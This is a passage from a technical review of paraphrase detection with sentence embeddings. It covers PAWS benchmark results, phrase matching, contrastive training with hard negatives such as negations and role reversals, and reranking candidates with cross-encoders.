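Paraphrases and non-paraphrases in PAWS also have similar word overlap. Peng and colleagues calculated an average Jaccard index of 0.85 for both groups in PAWS-Wiki, and 0.95 for paraphrases and 0.97 for non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP. A difference in overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores of untrained sentence encoders on PAWS-Wiki. But those scores are for older encoders and changes in word order, so they do not contradict Frias's finding about reversals.

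### Comparing phrases

One remedy is to keep the encoder but compare more than one vector per sentence. The phrase matching that Peng and colleagues tested does this without any retraining. For example, it splits "James ate some cheese" into "James ate" and "ate some cheese". It then finds the one-to-one matching of phrases that maximizes

Σₘ Σₙ CₘₙXₘₙ,

where Cₘₙ is the cosine of phrase m in one sentence and phrase n in the other, and Xₘₙ is 1 if the two are matched and 0 if not. The average cosine of the matched phrases replaces the cosine of the whole sentences. The last column for each dataset shows the effect of encoding the matched phrases again without the rest of their sentences. All scores are F1.

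| Encoder | PAWS-QQP: sentences | PAWS-QQP: phrases | PAWS-QQP: phrases alone | PAWS-Wiki: sentences | PAWS-Wiki: phrases | PAWS-Wiki: phrases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 37.1 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Sentence-BERT | 34.0 | 52.8 | 65.4 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| SimCSE | 36.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 65.0 | 67.3 |

A model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have an F1 score of about 44 on PAWS-QQP and 61 on PAWS-Wiki. Comparing whole sentences did no better, but comparing phrases gave higher scores, especially on PAWS-QQP. Grouping words by grammar mattered, since SimCSE scored only 34.3 on PAWS-QQP when the words were grouped at random.

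Peng, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate-Argument Based Bi-Encoder for Paraphrase Identification*, built the same kind of phrases into the sentence embedding and trained the whole model. The model gives each phrase vector hᵢ a learned score oᵢ and combines the phrases into

ĥ = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ).

It then joins ĥ to the ordinary average of the tokens. This lets the model give more weight to the phrases that matter and adds only 3,840 parameters to the model's 109 million. The change raised Sentence-BERT's F1 score from 66.0 to 68.9 on PAWS-QQP and from 81.6 to 82.6 on PAWS-Wiki, and left the score on ordinary Quora questions unchanged.

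Training on PAWS pairs improves the score far more than adding phrases does. Even without phrases, the trained Sentence-BERT reached 81.6 on PAWS-Wiki, about 20 points above its score before that training. The trained version also does not rely on cosine similarity. Instead, a classifier receives the element-wise absolute differences |u − v| and products u ∗ v of the two embeddings, u and v, so it can learn which dimensions encode the claim and ignore those that encode wording.

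### Training on reversals

Most embedding models learn by contrastive training, which moves the embedding of an anchor toward a related text, the positive, and away from other texts, the negatives. With s for cosine similarity, a common form of the loss is

L = −log [exp(s(a, p)/τ) / (exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(a, n)/τ))],

where a is the anchor, p the positive, n runs over the negatives and τ is a small constant.

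Negatives on unrelated topics teach the model almost nothing about reversals. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the anchor's similarity is 0.80 to the paraphrase and 0.10 to each unrelated text. Relative to the paraphrase, each unrelated text contributes e⁻¹⁴, or less than a millionth. Even with 1,000 of them, the loss is below 0.001, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct. A single reversal with a similarity of 0.85 contributes e¹ ≈ 2.7 and raises the loss to about 1.3.

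Researchers call such difficult examples hard negatives. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a training set with 50,000 anchors. For the anchor "I will go to school", the negative is "I will not go to school" and the positive is "I will probably go to school". Training on these examples should make a model more sensitive to negation, but it may also teach the model to overlook the difference between certain and probable events.

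Training on hard negatives can make embeddings worse at other tasks. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) added 23,857 examples of changed negation, word order or spatial relations to 100,000 ordinary search examples. The resulting models generalized less well at dense retrieval, the task of finding documents by comparing embeddings. In the added examples, each anchor sentence was its own positive, so these examples taught the models to separate sentences with similar wording but not to bring together sentences that say the same thing in different words.

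The order of training examples may also matter. *Negative Matters* (2025) reports that moving from easy to hard negatives gave better and more stable results than the reverse order, a random order or a fixed level of difficulty. Those results come from a general embedding benchmark, so they don't show whether the order helps with reversals.

Contrastive training on the right pairs can still work, since Fedorova and Musatow used it to teach LaBSE to recognize many role swaps.

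### Reranking with a cross-encoder

Many search systems combine the two designs to get both speed and accuracy. A bi-encoder finds a short list of candidates, and a cross-encoder then processes each candidate together with the query and reorders the list. When matching 10,000 sentences against each other with 50 candidates each, the cross-encoder processes 500,000 pairs instead of nearly 50 million.

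Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, tested the second step on groups of four candidates. One was a true paraphrase of the target sentence. The others were copies of the target with one, two or three pairs of words or phrases swapped, so they shared all its words. The table shows how often each model ranked the paraphrase first. Guessing would score 25%. For the last column, the researchers used back translation to lower the paraphrase's overlap with the target from 95% to 60%.

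| Model | Design | PAWS-Wiki (%) | PAWS-QQP (%) | PAWS-QQP, less overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | cross-encoder | 85.3 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| BERT | cross-encoder | 77.6 | 69.8 | 65.1 |
| SimCSE, based on BERT | bi-encoder | 42.0 | 71.4 | 31.8 |
| Sentence-BERT, first version | bi-encoder | 35.6 | 74.6 | 28.6 |
| Sentence-BERT, second version | bi-encoder | 28.4 | 66.7 | 4.8 |

On PAWS-QQP, the bi-encoders did about as well as the cross-encoders until the paraphrase's wording changed. They then lost between 40 and 62 points, while the cross-encoders lost fewer than five. The test has only 63 groups, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

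Some of the cross-encoders' advantage may come from their training data, because the researchers fine-tuned them on PAWS pairs but did not fine-tune the bi-encoders. The two Sentence-BERT models had already been trained on paraphrase datasets, yet overall they did no better than SimCSE. The cross-encoders also made many mistakes. In yes-or-no classification, they often labeled a sentence with a single swap as a paraphrase.

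A cross-encoder can also fail on text unlike its training data. When Frias tried replacing the cosine with an NLI cross-encoder, its AUROC was 0.83 on one set of rewritten instructions but 0.53 on another set written in a separate session. A formula that corrected the cosine for word overlap failed similarly, with its accuracy falling from 75% to 53%.

The order of the two sentences can also affect a model's prediction, although it doesn't affect whether they mean the same thing. Peng, Weir and colleagues cite earlier work in which cross-encoders' predictions changed on 2.7% to 8.5% of pairs when the sentences were swapped. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the scores would remove this inconsistency but double the computation.

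Reranking also can't recover a paraphrase that the bi-encoder left off the short list. If many sentences in the collection reuse the query's words, they can fill the list and keep out a paraphrase that is worded differently.
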